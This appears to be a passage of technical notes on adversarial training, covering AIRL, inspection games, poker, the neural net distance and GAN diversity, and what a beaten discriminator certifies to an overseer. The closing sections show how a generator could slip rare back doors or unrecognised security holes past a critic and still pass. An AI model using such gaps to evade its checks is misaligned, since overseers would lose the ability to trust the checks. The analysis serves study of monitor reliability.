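At equilibrium f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so it describes the expert's behaviour rather than its goal. If the expert turns left because the exit is on the left, f will still favour left after someone blocks the passage. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) therefore treats AIRL's score first as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than the alternatives in that situation. Calling the score a reward requires a separate argument about which part of it is immediate reward and which part reflects later reward. *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) objects that f only approximates the expert's underlying preferences, because AIRL does not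 separate out a normalising constant.

The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on future rewards and Φ is any function of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged in that environment. It can change the best policy once the environment works differently. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g(s) that depends only on the current state and a correction γh(s′) − h(s). They proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if three conditions hold:

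- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Each action has a single, certain outcome.
- The environment is "decomposable", which means that a chain of pairs connects all states, with each pair reachable in one step from a common state.

In one test, a four-legged robot learned to run and then had to move with its two front legs disabled and shrunk. A new policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward made the robot turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and the policy that GAIL had learned for the intact robot scored −58.8. AIRL rewards that also depended on the action failed to get the robot to move forward.

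Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) report in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that later researchers had less success with transfer. They argue that decomposability is too restrictive and replace it with a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy. Large random environments almost always satisfy this condition, so they attribute poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that decomposability is not restrictive enough, giving cases that satisfy it but fail the rank condition, where AIRL does not recover the reward.

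*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the environment is decomposable and meets the rank condition, but the expert's behaviour does not reveal the reward. The environment has two states, and the expert's reward is 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. The next state is random, with the same probabilities whatever the expert does. Because no action makes any difference, the opposite of the true reward also explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. The rank condition averages over the expert's actions, so it does not rule this case out. Fu and colleagues' proof avoids the problem by assuming that each action has a certain outcome.

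Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then add a second expert, in an environment where actions only slightly affect the next state. Perfect knowledge of both experts' policies would identify the true reward up to a constant. A finite number of recordings may not, because the opposite reward still fits both experts almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do determine the next state, a policy trained on the opposite reward tends to leave the truly rewarded state whenever it can. They prove that a reward learned from at least two experts transfers to any environment if the experts' own environments differ enough and the reward fits both closely. For a single expert, their guarantee covers only small changes to the environment.

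## When the critic's moves are random

A critic that has to answer "real" or "generated" cannot output one half, so at equilibrium it may have to choose its verdicts at random. Like a player who mixes rock, paper and scissors, it then cannot gain by favouring one verdict. A move chosen this way gives an observer no information in some games, but it does in others, such as poker.

In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each show one side of a coin. Even wins a penny from Odd if the sides match and loses one if they differ. If Odd shows heads with probability q, Even earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average by showing heads and 1 − 2q by showing tails. These are equal only when q is one half. At any other value, Even would always show the better side, and Odd could then win every round by showing the opposite one. Each player's payoffs therefore determine the other's equilibrium probabilities.

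Suppose that two heads now win Even 7 pennies, while Odd still loses only 1. Heads earns Even 7q − (1 − q), which equals 1 − 2q when q is 0.2. At the new equilibrium Odd shows heads only a fifth of the time. Even keeps to an even mix, although it was Even's prize that changed. (People in laboratory games tend to depart from this and show heads more often when heads pays them more.)

An onlooker who sees Even's coin learns nothing about Odd's. This is partly because the definition of the equilibrium assumes that the players randomise independently, as Barnett (2018) notes in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*. The players also have no private knowledge when they choose, so their coins can't reveal any.

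### Why an ideal discriminator does not toss a coin

A GAN's discriminator could randomise by drawing one of several discriminators for each item, but it would score better by averaging their ratings. Take a real image that one discriminator rates 0.9 and another rates 0.3. Drawing between them at random scores ½(log 0.9 + log 0.3) = −0.65 on average, while the average rating of 0.6 scores log 0.6 = −0.51. If the image is generated, the random draw scores ½(log 0.1 + log 0.7) = −1.33 and the average rating scores log 0.4 = −0.92. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of an average is never below the average of the logs. The averaged discriminator therefore scores at least as well on every item, and strictly better wherever the ratings differ.

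Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018) proved in *Fictitious GAN* that letting both players randomise adds no new equilibrium to the original GAN, so the discriminator still outputs one half at equilibrium. In their proof, a generator that draws at random from several networks produces the same items, with the same probabilities, as a single generator with the average distribution. The discriminator's best response is a single fixed rule, the usual formula applied to that average.

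Ge and colleagues used the result to design a training method. If each player in the circles-and-squares example jumps straight to its best response, the generator switches endlessly between making only circles and only squares, because the discriminator always rates the missing shape as certainly real. In their method, each player instead responds to the average of all its opponent's earlier versions, a procedure called fictitious play. If every response is optimal, the average of the generators approaches the data and the newest discriminator's output approaches one half.

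The individual generators need not converge. In an example with two possible outcomes, Ge and colleagues show that each new generator still produces only one of them, while the average over all the generators converges to the data. An overseer who saw this discriminator output one half would learn something about the whole collection of saved generators, but the newest one might still produce only squares.

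When the payoff is linear instead of concave, averaging and random drawing do equally well. In the toy game, one player tries to increase the product xy and the other tries to decrease it. Ge and colleagues show that if both numbers must lie between −10 and 10, the players are at equilibrium when both choose 0, and also when both choose 10 or −10 with equal probability. The Wasserstein GAN's payoff is also linear in the critic's scores. Its critic could toss a coin to decide whether to score circles 1 and squares 0 or the reverse. The generator would then face an average score of one half for both shapes and would have no reason to change.

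### Critics that have to randomise

The averaging argument requires the average to be one of the critic's options. A critic limited to two labels cannot output "halfway between real and generated" unless its designers add a label such as "tie". A neural network critic has a similar limitation, because the average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any network in the same class.

Barnett explains that this generally removes the guarantee of an equilibrium in pure strategies. A theorem by Glicksberg still guarantees one in mixed strategies if the networks' parameters lie in a closed and bounded range and the payoffs change continuously with them. A generator that plays a mixed strategy draws all its parameters at random, and the resulting network then produces random images.

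For a case where the critic has to toss a coin, suppose that its class contains only two rules. The circle rule labels every circle "real" and every square "generated", and the square rule does the opposite. The critic's reward is its accuracy on equal numbers of real and generated images. If it always used the circle rule, the generator would make only circles and pass every time, and the critic would then want to switch rules. If c is the generator's share of circles, the two accuracies are

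circle rule: ½(0.8 + 1 − c), square rule: ½(0.2 + c).

These are equal when c is 0.8, so mixing the two rules is optimal for the critic only if the generator matches the data. Matching the data is optimal for the generator only if the critic picks each rule half the time. A circle then has a 50% chance of being labeled "real" whether it comes from the data or the generator, so the label carries no information about its origin. An overseer who knew which rule the critic had used could work out the image's shape from its label, but still not its origin.

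In this contest, the verdicts are uninformative because the real and generated distributions are the same, as in the ideal GAN, not because the critic flips a coin. If the critic class also contained the rule "call everything real", the critic could use that rule at equilibrium without randomising, and its verdicts would be just as uninformative. If the generator could never make more than 70 percent circles, the distributions would differ, and the critic would use the circle rule every time and be right 55 percent of the time.

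### An inspection game

In other contests the critic has to decide whether to look at all. Game theorists have studied this decision in arms control, tax audits and ticket checks. In a simple version, an inspectee can comply with a rule or violate it while an inspector decides whether to inspect. The inspector loses 1 by inspecting, but an inspection always catches a violation in time to prevent damage. If a violation goes undetected, the inspector loses 10 and the inspectee gains 2. A violator who is caught loses 8. The table gives the inspector's payoff first.

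| | Comply | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | −1, 0 | −1, −8 |
| **Do not inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee complies, and the inspections are then a waste of money. If the inspector stops, the inspectee starts violating. As in matching pennies, each side's payoffs determine the other side's probabilities:

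- The inspector is indifferent when the cost of inspecting, 1, equals the expected cost of not inspecting, which is 10 times the violation rate. The inspectee therefore violates 10 percent of the time.
- The inspectee is indifferent when a violation earns zero on average. At an inspection rate p it earns 2(1 − p) − 8p = 2 − 10p, so the inspector inspects 20 percent of the time.

If the penalty rises from 8 to 18, a violation earns 2 − 20p, and the inspection rate falls to 10 percent. The violation rate stays at 10 percent because the inspector's payoffs have not changed. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested this prediction in an experiment, and the results supported it.

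The prediction holds only if the penalty doesn't affect the inspector's payoffs. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. At equilibrium, the operator checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.50 per check, the operator checks 5 percent of passengers and 2.5 percent travel without a ticket. Doubling the fine halves both percentages.

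### The decision to inspect and what the inspection finds

In the first inspection game, with the penalty at 8, the inspector inspects in 200 out of 1,000 periods on average. Violations occur in 20 of these 200 periods and in 80 of the other 800. The violation rate is 10 percent in both groups, so an overseer who hears that an inspection took place learns nothing about whether the inspectee violated.

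An inspection shows for certain whether a violation has occurred, which removes all 0.469 bits of prior uncertainty. Its result is therefore as informative as possible, even though the equilibrium is fully mixed. Inspections happen in only a fifth of periods, so the overseer receives 0.094 bits per period on average. The higher penalty halves this to 0.047 bits per period, although violations are just as common as before.

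A critic that pays to run a test on some items and reports the results is in the inspector's position. If it picks items without regard to their quality, its reports still carry information about quality, but its choice of items doesn't.

The inspector doesn't need to randomize. Suppose that its cost varies from day to day, with every value between 0.9 and 1.1 equally likely, and that only the inspector knows the day's cost. It could inspect whenever the cost is below 0.94. To the inspectee, inspections would seem to happen at random on 20 percent of days. The inspectee would now violate 9.4 percent of the time, the rate at which the inspector breaks even on an inspection costing 0.94. Anyone who saw an inspection would learn that the inspector's cost was low that day, but still nothing about the inspectee. A trained critic is usually a fixed function of its input, so its random-looking labels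 may likewise depend on some detail of the item that is unrelated to the item's origin.

The decision to inspect becomes informative as soon as the inspectee can react to it. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost, whereas at equilibrium the fines would exactly cover the cost. Avenhaus suggests that one reason is that habitual fare dodgers often recognise inspectors before the check begins. If they get off in time, violations are rarer where inspectors appear than elsewhere.

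Contests with several rounds can have the same effect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections and an inspectee who can count them. In one example, the inspector has one inspection for three periods, the inspectee intends up to two violations, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from a successful violation. The inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. If it doesn't, it inspects in the second with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the third. If an inspection in the first period finds nothing, the inspectee violates in both remaining periods. If the inspection is still unused in the third period, the inspectee complies. Within the first period, the inspector's choice is independent of the inspectee's, but an onlooker who knows when the inspection took place can predict what happens later.

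### Announced inspections

So far both sides have chosen at the same time. An inspector that can commit to an inspection rate in advance does better. Suppose it announces that it will inspect 21 percent of the time and uses a public random draw to prove that it does. The inspectee's expected payoff from a violation is now 0.79 × 2 − 0.21 × 8 = −0.10, so it complies. The inspector's average loss falls from 1 to 0.21 per period, while the inspectee's average payoff stays at zero.

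Game theorists call this **inspector leadership**, and von Stengel credits Michael Maschler with introducing it in 1966. In theory the inspector can announce a rate of exactly 20 percent, which leaves the inspectee indifferent between complying and violating. In the only equilibrium where the inspectee responds optimally to every possible announcement, it complies at 20 percent, because otherwise the inspector would raise the rate slightly. The commitment has to be binding, because once the inspectee complies, the inspector would save money by skipping the inspections, and an inspectee who expected that would go back to violating.

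The inspections then never find a violation, but violations would return if the inspections stopped. An overseer who looked only at the findings might conclude that the inspections were useless.

Real inspections also produce errors. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes inspection as a statistical test in which the party being tested can manipulate the data. Avenhaus considers an inspector who always runs the test and announces how sensitive it will be. A more sensitive test misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, which harm both sides. The inspectee complies if its expected loss from false alarms is smaller than its expected loss from violating. The inspector's best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate that makes the inspectee comply, and because the inspectee then commits no violations, every alarm is false.

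With the same gain of 2 and penalty of 8, suppose a false alarm lowers the inspectee's payoff by 1 and the test raises an alarm in 5 percent of compliant periods. The average payoff from complying is then −0.05. If the test detects 20.5 percent of violations, the average payoff from a violation is also 0.795 × 2 − 0.205 × 8 = −0.05, so the inspectee is just willing to comply at this detection rate.

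An alarm from this test has a likelihood ratio of 0.205/0.05, or 4.1. If 10 percent of periods contained violations, an alarm would raise the probability of a violation to 31 percent. But the announcement has reduced the violation rate to zero, so the probability stays at zero even after an alarm. The random smoke alarm, by contrast, is uninformative because its likelihood ratio is 1. An overseer could tell the two apart by planting violations. The inspector's test would flag them about four times as often as compliant periods, while a random alarm would flag both equally often.

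In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) extended the model to a series of tests. The inspector announces in advance which observations will trigger an alarm at each stage. If neither side cares when an alarm comes, only the overall rates of false alarms and missed violations matter. They note that various international safeguards systems announce their procedures this way.

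### A bet that reveals something

In poker, unlike in these games, one player acts on private information. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyse the last round of betting between two players. The first player knows whether their hand is strong (certain to win) or weak (certain to lose), and can bet or check. If they check, the better hand wins the pot. If they bet, the second player can fold, which gives up the pot, or call by matching the bet, and then the better hand wins the pot and both bets.

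Suppose the pot and the bet are both 1, and strong and weak hands are equally likely. At equilibrium the first player bets every strong hand and bluffs with half the weak ones, and the second player calls half the bets. Out of 100 hands, 50 are strong bets, 25 are bluffs, and 25 are checks. A bet therefore raises the probability of a strong hand from 1/2 to 50/75, or 2/3, and a check lowers it to zero. On average, seeing the first player's action removes 0.311 of the one bit of uncertainty about the hand.

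The second player is nevertheless indifferent after a bet. A call wins 2 (the pot and the bet) against a bluff and loses 1 against a strong hand, so it earns ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0 on average, the same as folding. The information in the bet causes this indifference. If the first player bet every hand, the probability of a strong hand after a bet would still be one half, and a call would earn ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 on average.

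The stakes determine how much the second player learns. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* describes a case where the bet equals the pot and the first player has a strong hand only a quarter of the time. The first player should then bluff with a sixth of the weak hands. Out of 100 hands, the first player bets 25 strong hands and bluffs with 12.5 weak ones, so a bet again means a strong hand with probability 2/3. The first player always bluffs at the rate that makes the second player indifferent between calling and folding. Because the starting probability was lower, the first player's action carries more information than before, about 0.47 bits.

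In this game, a bet carries information about the hand only when the equilibrium is mixed, which it no longer is once strong hands are common enough. With a pot of 1 and a bet of 1, Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas put the threshold at a 2/3 probability of a strong hand. Above it, both strategies are pure. The first player bets every hand, so a bet gives no information, and the second player always folds.

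### Information and its value for a decision

An onlooker can profit from seeing the first player's bet even though the second player cannot. Suppose an onlooker to the original game can wager 1 at even odds on whether the hand is strong. A wager placed before the first player acts gains nothing on average. An onlooker who wagers on "strong" after a bet and "weak" after a check is right 75 percent of the time and gains an average of 0.5 per hand. The second player sees the same action but cannot profit from the bet because the first player's bluffing rate is tuned to the second player's stakes.

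Randomising therefore does not guarantee that a critic's verdicts are uninformative. A verdict carries no information about a fact if the critic gives each verdict with the same probability whether or not the fact is true. Otherwise, it carries none only if the fact is already certain, as it is under inspector leadership. The critic with two rules meets the first condition for an image's origin, and the decision to inspect meets it for a violation within a single period. An inspection's findings do not meet it, and neither does a bet.

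A player's indifference is a weaker condition than zero mutual information. It means only that two actions have the same expected payoff given what the player knows. If a verdict has zero mutual information with the fact, nobody whose payoff depends on that fact can profit from the verdict, whatever their stakes. But a verdict that is worthless to one player in one decision may still be valuable to somebody else.

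Suppose a critic in the first player's position examines programs, half of which have a serious flaw. It objects to every flawed program and, as a bluff, to half of the sound ones. The program's author can concede or contest the objection at the same stakes as in the poker hand, and is indifferent between the two. An overseer then decides whether to release the program. The overseer loses 10 by releasing a flawed program and 6 by holding back any program.

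Without the critic, the overseer would release every program, at an average cost of 5. After an objection, the probability of a flaw is 2/3, so releasing the program would cost 6.67 on average. Holding it back costs 6, so the overseer should do that instead. If the critic doesn't object, the program is certainly sound and should be released. The critic objects to 75% of programs, so following it costs an average of 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 per program, which is 0.5 less than releasing everything. If holding a program back cost 8, the overseer would release it even after an objection, and the same verdicts would have no value for this decision.

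## What a beaten discriminator certifies when models and data are finite

In the ideal case, if the discriminator cannot tell generated images from real ones, the generator has matched the data. In practice, the discriminator is a network of fixed size trained on a finite number of images, so its failure shows at most that no discriminator in its class can tell the generated images from the real ones in these samples.

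Suppose circles and squares each come in a million equally common shades, and the critic class contains only rules about shape. If a generator can make just five images, four circles and one square, and this matches the real share of each shape, the best critic in the class outputs one half for every image. A critic that recognised shades could tell whether almost any image was real or generated, because a real image has only about 3 chances in a million of matching one of the five. Each image therefore contains almost a full bit of information about its origin, but no critic in the class can extract it.

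### The neural net distance

The total variation distance is the largest advantage that any discriminator could achieve. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, restricted the search to a class F of networks with a given architecture:

d_F(μ, ν) = max over D in F of | average of D(x) under μ − average of D(x) under ν |.

This is called the **neural net distance**. (A version for the original GAN applies logarithms to the outputs.) In the example with shades, the neural net distance is zero, while the total variation distance is almost 1.

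Training works with samples, so a distance is useful only if its value on samples is close to its value on the full distributions. Arora and colleagues say that such a distance "generalises", and they showed that the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance do not. They compared a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in many dimensions with a finite sample drawn from it. Even for large samples, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was log 2, its maximum, and the Wasserstein distance was at least 1.1. This happens because a sample is a list of points, and a critic that can be any function can check whether an item is on the list. A generator that matched the data perfectly would therefore still look far from it, because its sample and the real one would have no points in common, while a generator that only reproduced the training images would look perfect.

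The neural net distance avoids this because a network of limited size cannot store an arbitrary list. Suppose a critic labels images "real" or "generated" and has p parameters of 16 bits each, so there are 2^(16p) possible critics. For any one critic, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most 2 exp(−2mε²) that the share of "real" labels on m sampled images differs from the true share by more than ε. Multiplying by the number of critics bounds the probability that any of them is off by that much. This bound becomes tiny once m passes about 5.5p/ε², which is roughly 550 million images for a million parameters and an ε of 0.1. The theorem of Arora and colleagues replaces the 16 bits with a limit on how fast the output changes with the parameters, and it also requires about p/ε² samples, up to a logarithmic factor.

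### A short list that passes for the data

Unfortunately, the same calculation implies that a generator can pass this test by outputting only memorized images. If it picks at random from a fixed list of m randomly drawn real images, and m is about p/ε² (again ignoring the logarithm), every critic with p parameters labels its outputs "real" at nearly the same rate as the data as a whole. No such critic then has an advantage above ε, even if the data contain vastly more images than the list.

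More training data would not help, because the result already compares the list with the full distribution, and the limit is the critic's capacity. The images on the list also need not come from the training set, so searching for copies of training images might not reveal the problem.

For a discriminator with millions of parameters, p/ε² is very large. The result therefore shows that beating the discriminator does not rule out a lack of diversity in practical GANs, but it does not prove that they lack diversity. Shorter lists may also pass, because p/ε² is only an upper bound on the length needed.

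A larger discriminator could detect shorter lists, but it could also tell apart two finite samples from the same distribution. *The Minimax Principle II* gives the example of a network somewhat larger than d³, which can distinguish two samples of d³ points from the same d-dimensional Gaussian. Even a perfect generator would appear to fail against such a critic. These notes describe it as an open question whether a much larger discriminator can prevent the loss of diversity. *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste* (2026) summarises later theory as a trade-off in which a critic class that is too large generalises poorly and one that is too small misses differences.

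### An approximate equilibrium for any data

Arora and colleagues also asked why the generator so often wins, even on complicated data. They assumed that, for any single image, the generator class includes a network that produces almost exactly that image every time. A mixture of infinitely many such networks could reproduce the data exactly. A finite mixture of about p/ε² networks, drawn at random from the infinite one and used equally often, fools every discriminator with p parameters to within ε.

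This finite mixture and a discriminator that always outputs one half form an approximate equilibrium, because the generator gains nothing by changing against a constant discriminator and the discriminator can gain at most ε. The proof makes no assumption about the data. Arora and colleagues also implemented the mixture as a single network, one layer deeper and with roughly p² parameters, in which a selector switches off all the component networks except one.

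Any dataset therefore allows a near-equilibrium at one half, however little of it the generator covers. Each component may produce only a single image, in which case the mixture is just another short list of images. Arora and colleagues add that if the visual cortex resembles a network of moderate capacity, images can look realistic to people even though the generator has not learned the distribution.

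### Counting distinct images

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether this happens in practice. Nobody can look through every image a generator might produce, so they used the birthday paradox. Among 23 people there are 253 pairs, enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. Likewise, if a generator chooses evenly among N images, duplicates become likely in a batch of around √N.

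They generated a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and inspected these by eye for near-duplicates. If half of all batches of size s contain a duplicate, the generator has at most about s² distinct images.

The first tests used GANs trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. For DCGAN, a standard GAN, batches of about 400 images were enough to produce duplicates, which implies fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. A mixture of three DCGANs did no better. ALI, a different design, needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million. The closest training photographs found were clearly different from the duplicates, so the generators had not simply memorised the data.

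On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, they tested a GAN that generates each category separately. Batches of 50 were enough to find near-duplicates among cars and frogs, which suggests about 2,500 distinct images in each category, while aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed batches of 500. The test was inconclusive for bedrooms, where the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern. It also failed on variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator, because the faces they produced were too blurred to compare.

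When Arora and Zhang enlarged DCGAN's discriminator and kept everything else fixed, the number of distinct faces the generator produced grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This agrees with the factor p in the theory, although they called the experiment crude.

Duplicates measure repetition, not the size of the support. If a generator makes one image 10 percent of the time and spreads the rest of its output over billions of others, a batch of 20 will probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang reply that such a generator has failed anyway. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026), a paper on language models, makes the distinction explicit. It draws many continuations of a text and divides the number of pairs by the number of matching pairs to get an "effective" number of continuations. This number would be about 100 for a generator like the one above.

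### Later measurements

Image generation has since moved largely to diffusion models, most of which are trained to remove noise from images, without a discriminator. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) compared both kinds of generator on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the table below, recall is roughly the share of real images that lie close to some generated image, and the Vendi score is an effective number of distinct images.

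| Source of images | Type | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet itself | real data | – | 2,534 |
| ADM | diffusion model | 0.79 | 2,280 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.74 | 2,210 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 0.74 | 2,174 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 0.44 | 1,655 |

The newer GANs are much closer to the data than BigGAN, but every generator falls short of the real images. This includes the diffusion model, which is trained without a critic, so a weak critic cannot fully explain the missing diversity.

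Other recent comparisons give a similar ranking. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) reports a recall of 0.59 for its new GAN on small ImageNet images, against 0.48 for a version of BigGAN and about 0.63 for many diffusion models. The absolute numbers are less reliable than the ranking. For example, *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists a recall of 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL, well below the 0.74 in the table. *CADMA* (2026) argues that most measures of this kind overestimate coverage because they depend on whether generated images reach a region, not on how the generator divides its output among regions.

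A lack of diversity can be even better hidden in generated text. Researchers often judge text generators by two averages, one for how predictable each text is to another language model and one for how varied its words are. *Open CDLM* (2026) took one well-chosen text and repeated it 512 times. Both averages were better than for a varied collection. Perplexity, where lower means more predictable, fell from 26.0 to 2.5, and the variety of words rose slightly. But MAUVE, which compares whole distributions, fell from 0.96 to 0.004. A frozen critic that scores items one at a time has the same weakness as the averages, because if it gives an image one half, it gives each of a thousand copies the same score. Only a discriminator that is still learning could respond to the repetition.

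### Whether a stronger critic class would help

The short list passes because the critic is too small for the data, but a critic far larger than the generator can also fail. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves this, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from true randomness, and "local" means that each output bit depends on only a few input bits. From 100 random bits, it can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ strings of length 200, so it misses almost all of them.

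Chen and colleagues built a similar generator for continuous data from a network with a small, fixed number of layers. Its output is far from the target in Wasserstein distance, yet no discriminator of polynomial size can detect the difference, even with unlimited data. They also trained a discriminator against a well-known candidate for a pseudorandom generator, and it could not distinguish the output from uniform noise. These generators were constructed deliberately, and the proof gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce one.

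Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, obtained a more encouraging result by designing the critic for a particular class of generators. If both the data and the generator's output are Gaussian, single-layer critics are enough to make the neural net distance match the Wasserstein distance, up to a factor that depends on the dimension and the range of spreads allowed. They proved a similar result for invertible networks, which always turn different noise inputs into different images, but there the discriminator needs a special architecture and one more layer than the generator. A small neural net distance then guarantees that the generator has not dropped a significant part of the data.

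This is compatible with the short-list result because an invertible network fed with continuous noise cannot produce only a short list of outputs. The guarantee depends on knowing the class of possible generators, and Bai and colleagues' main results also assume that this class contains the true distribution. They suspected that poor diversity in practice came from incomplete training, and observed that a well-trained discriminator can often still separate a finished GAN's images from real ones.

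A similar guarantee exists for language models that train without a critic. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, considered tests that read the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens (words or pieces of words), which come from either the document or the model. A test with advantage α can be used to adjust the model's probabilities and lower the average prediction loss by at least α²/4k per token. If a slightly larger model lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k, one can therefore conclude, without finding or training a test, that no test up to a certain size has an advantage above ε against the smaller model.

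For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the loss must level off to within 0.000025 per token. The proof covers recurrent networks, an older architecture than the one behind today's chatbots. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each size, and it lets the model's running time grow faster than exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala therefore explain how prediction alone could produce text that passes such tests, but their theorem does not guarantee that any existing chatbot produces such text.

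### Contests with no equilibrium

The guarantees for GANs apply when the critic performs as well as any in its class can. Training may stop before the critic reaches that point, and some GANs have no equilibrium. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves that no equilibrium exists for several standard GANs whose generators cannot match the data.

In one of their cases, the real data are numbers from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. The generator can produce a bell curve with any centre, but its standard deviation cannot exceed 1. The critic is that of a Wasserstein GAN. The game is zero-sum, so at equilibrium the generator must play the curve that does best against an optimal critic. Here that curve is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Real numbers tend to lie further from zero than generated ones, so the critic's best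 response is to score each number by its distance from zero. The average score is then 1.6 for the real data and 0.8 for the generator's output. But if the critic keeps this rule, the generator can raise its average score to about 3.0 by centring its curve on 3. The critic would respond by penalising large numbers and the generator would move again, so no pair of pure strategies is stable.

Failure to match the data does not always have this effect. If the real standard deviation is 0.5 and the generator's cannot go below 1, the critic gives higher scores to numbers close to zero. The generator's numbers are already as close to zero as it can make them, so the generator does not change. In this equilibrium the critic's scores still vary from one number to another, as they did against the generator that could make at most 70 percent circles.

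Farnia and Ozdaglar then checked whether finished training runs had reached an equilibrium. They trained three common kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on CelebA for 200,000 generator steps, froze each discriminator, and trained the generator for another 10,000. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its score. In all six runs, its score improved rapidly while its images deteriorated. These discriminators were therefore not flat over all the images the generator could produce.

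A finite sample can remove the equilibrium even when the generator can match the data. In *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes*, Zhang (2022) studied generators of random signals whose statistics stay the same over time. For one family of discriminators, chance differences between the real and generated samples almost surely ruled out an equilibrium. A second family, built to respect the signal's symmetry, gave exactly one equilibrium, which approached the true generator as the sample grew. Zhang also found that in some cases training can settle near the true generator at a point that is not an equilibrium. A run without an equilibrium may therefore still produce a good generator, but the overseer has to verify that in some other way.

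The same gap between equilibrium and training limits the short-list result. *The Minimax Principle II* recounts an objection by Schaefer, Zheng and Anandkumar that real training never settles and that its movement may shape what the generator learns. Theory has yet to close this gap, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), which reviews convergence results for GANs, still relies on a lemma that assumes exact minimisation of the training objective.

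### What the certificate covers

Suppose training succeeds and no critic in the class has an advantage above ε. Then any property a critic in the class can recognise is as common in the generator's output as in the reference data, to within ε. This certifies that the output resembles the reference data in those properties. How useful that is to an overseer depends on the data, the critic class and ε.

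The test compares a model's output with the data, including any errors in the data. Cao and Vempala give the example of a model trained on mathematical derivations whose correctness a small network can check. If all the derivations in the data are correct, a model that passes the test must be correct nearly all the time. But if 5 percent of them contain errors and ε is 1 percent, the model must make errors in 4 to 6 percent of its own derivations to pass. A model that made none would fail, because the critic could use the errors to pick out the real derivations.

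Beating the discriminator shows only that the generator matches the data on properties that critics in the class can recognise. If none of them can recognise a certain security hole, the generator could put it into every program it writes and still beat the discriminator. The result doesn't guarantee diverse output either, because a generator that repeats a short list of programs can reproduce the frequency of every property the class recognises.

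A generator with rare faults can pass even when the critic recognises those faults perfectly. Suppose no reference program contains a back door (a hidden way in for an attacker) and the generator adds one to one program in a thousand. A critic that spots every back door has an advantage of only 0.001, and with equal numbers of real and generated programs it can be right 50.05 percent of the time. A certificate with an ε of 0.01 would still hold if one generated program in a hundred had a back door.

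The certificate also holds only under the conditions of the test. In Cao and Vempala's theorem, the model continues documents that begin like those in its training data. If a user gives the model an unusual opening, the guarantee does not cover the continuation, even if the model passed every test in the class.

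## How to tell a beaten critic from a broken one

When a critic's verdicts stay at one half, or its accuracy stays at chance, the generator may have matched the data as closely as any critic in the class can tell. But the critic may also have failed for other reasons:

- It has had too little training to tell anything apart.
- It has forgotten faults that it used to catch, because each round of training shows it only the generator's latest output.
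- It has memorised its training images, so it recognises those but does little better than guess on new ones.

Constant output is weaker evidence of equilibrium the more often failed runs also produce it. Suppose an overseer thinks training is equally likely to have reached equilibrium or failed to reach it. Every run at equilibrium produces constant output, and so do 40 percent of failed runs. Out of 100 runs, 50 are at equilibrium and 20 others also produce constant output, so seeing it raises the probability of equilibrium from 50 percent to 50/70, or 71 percent. If only 10 percent of failed runs produced constant output, the probability would rise to 91 percent, and if all of them did, it would stay at 50 percent.

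More of the same verdicts won't raise the figure, because every explanation predicts them. The overseer needs a test whose result depends on which explanation is right, such as training a second critic or showing the original critic items with known faults.

### Memorised photographs in BigGAN

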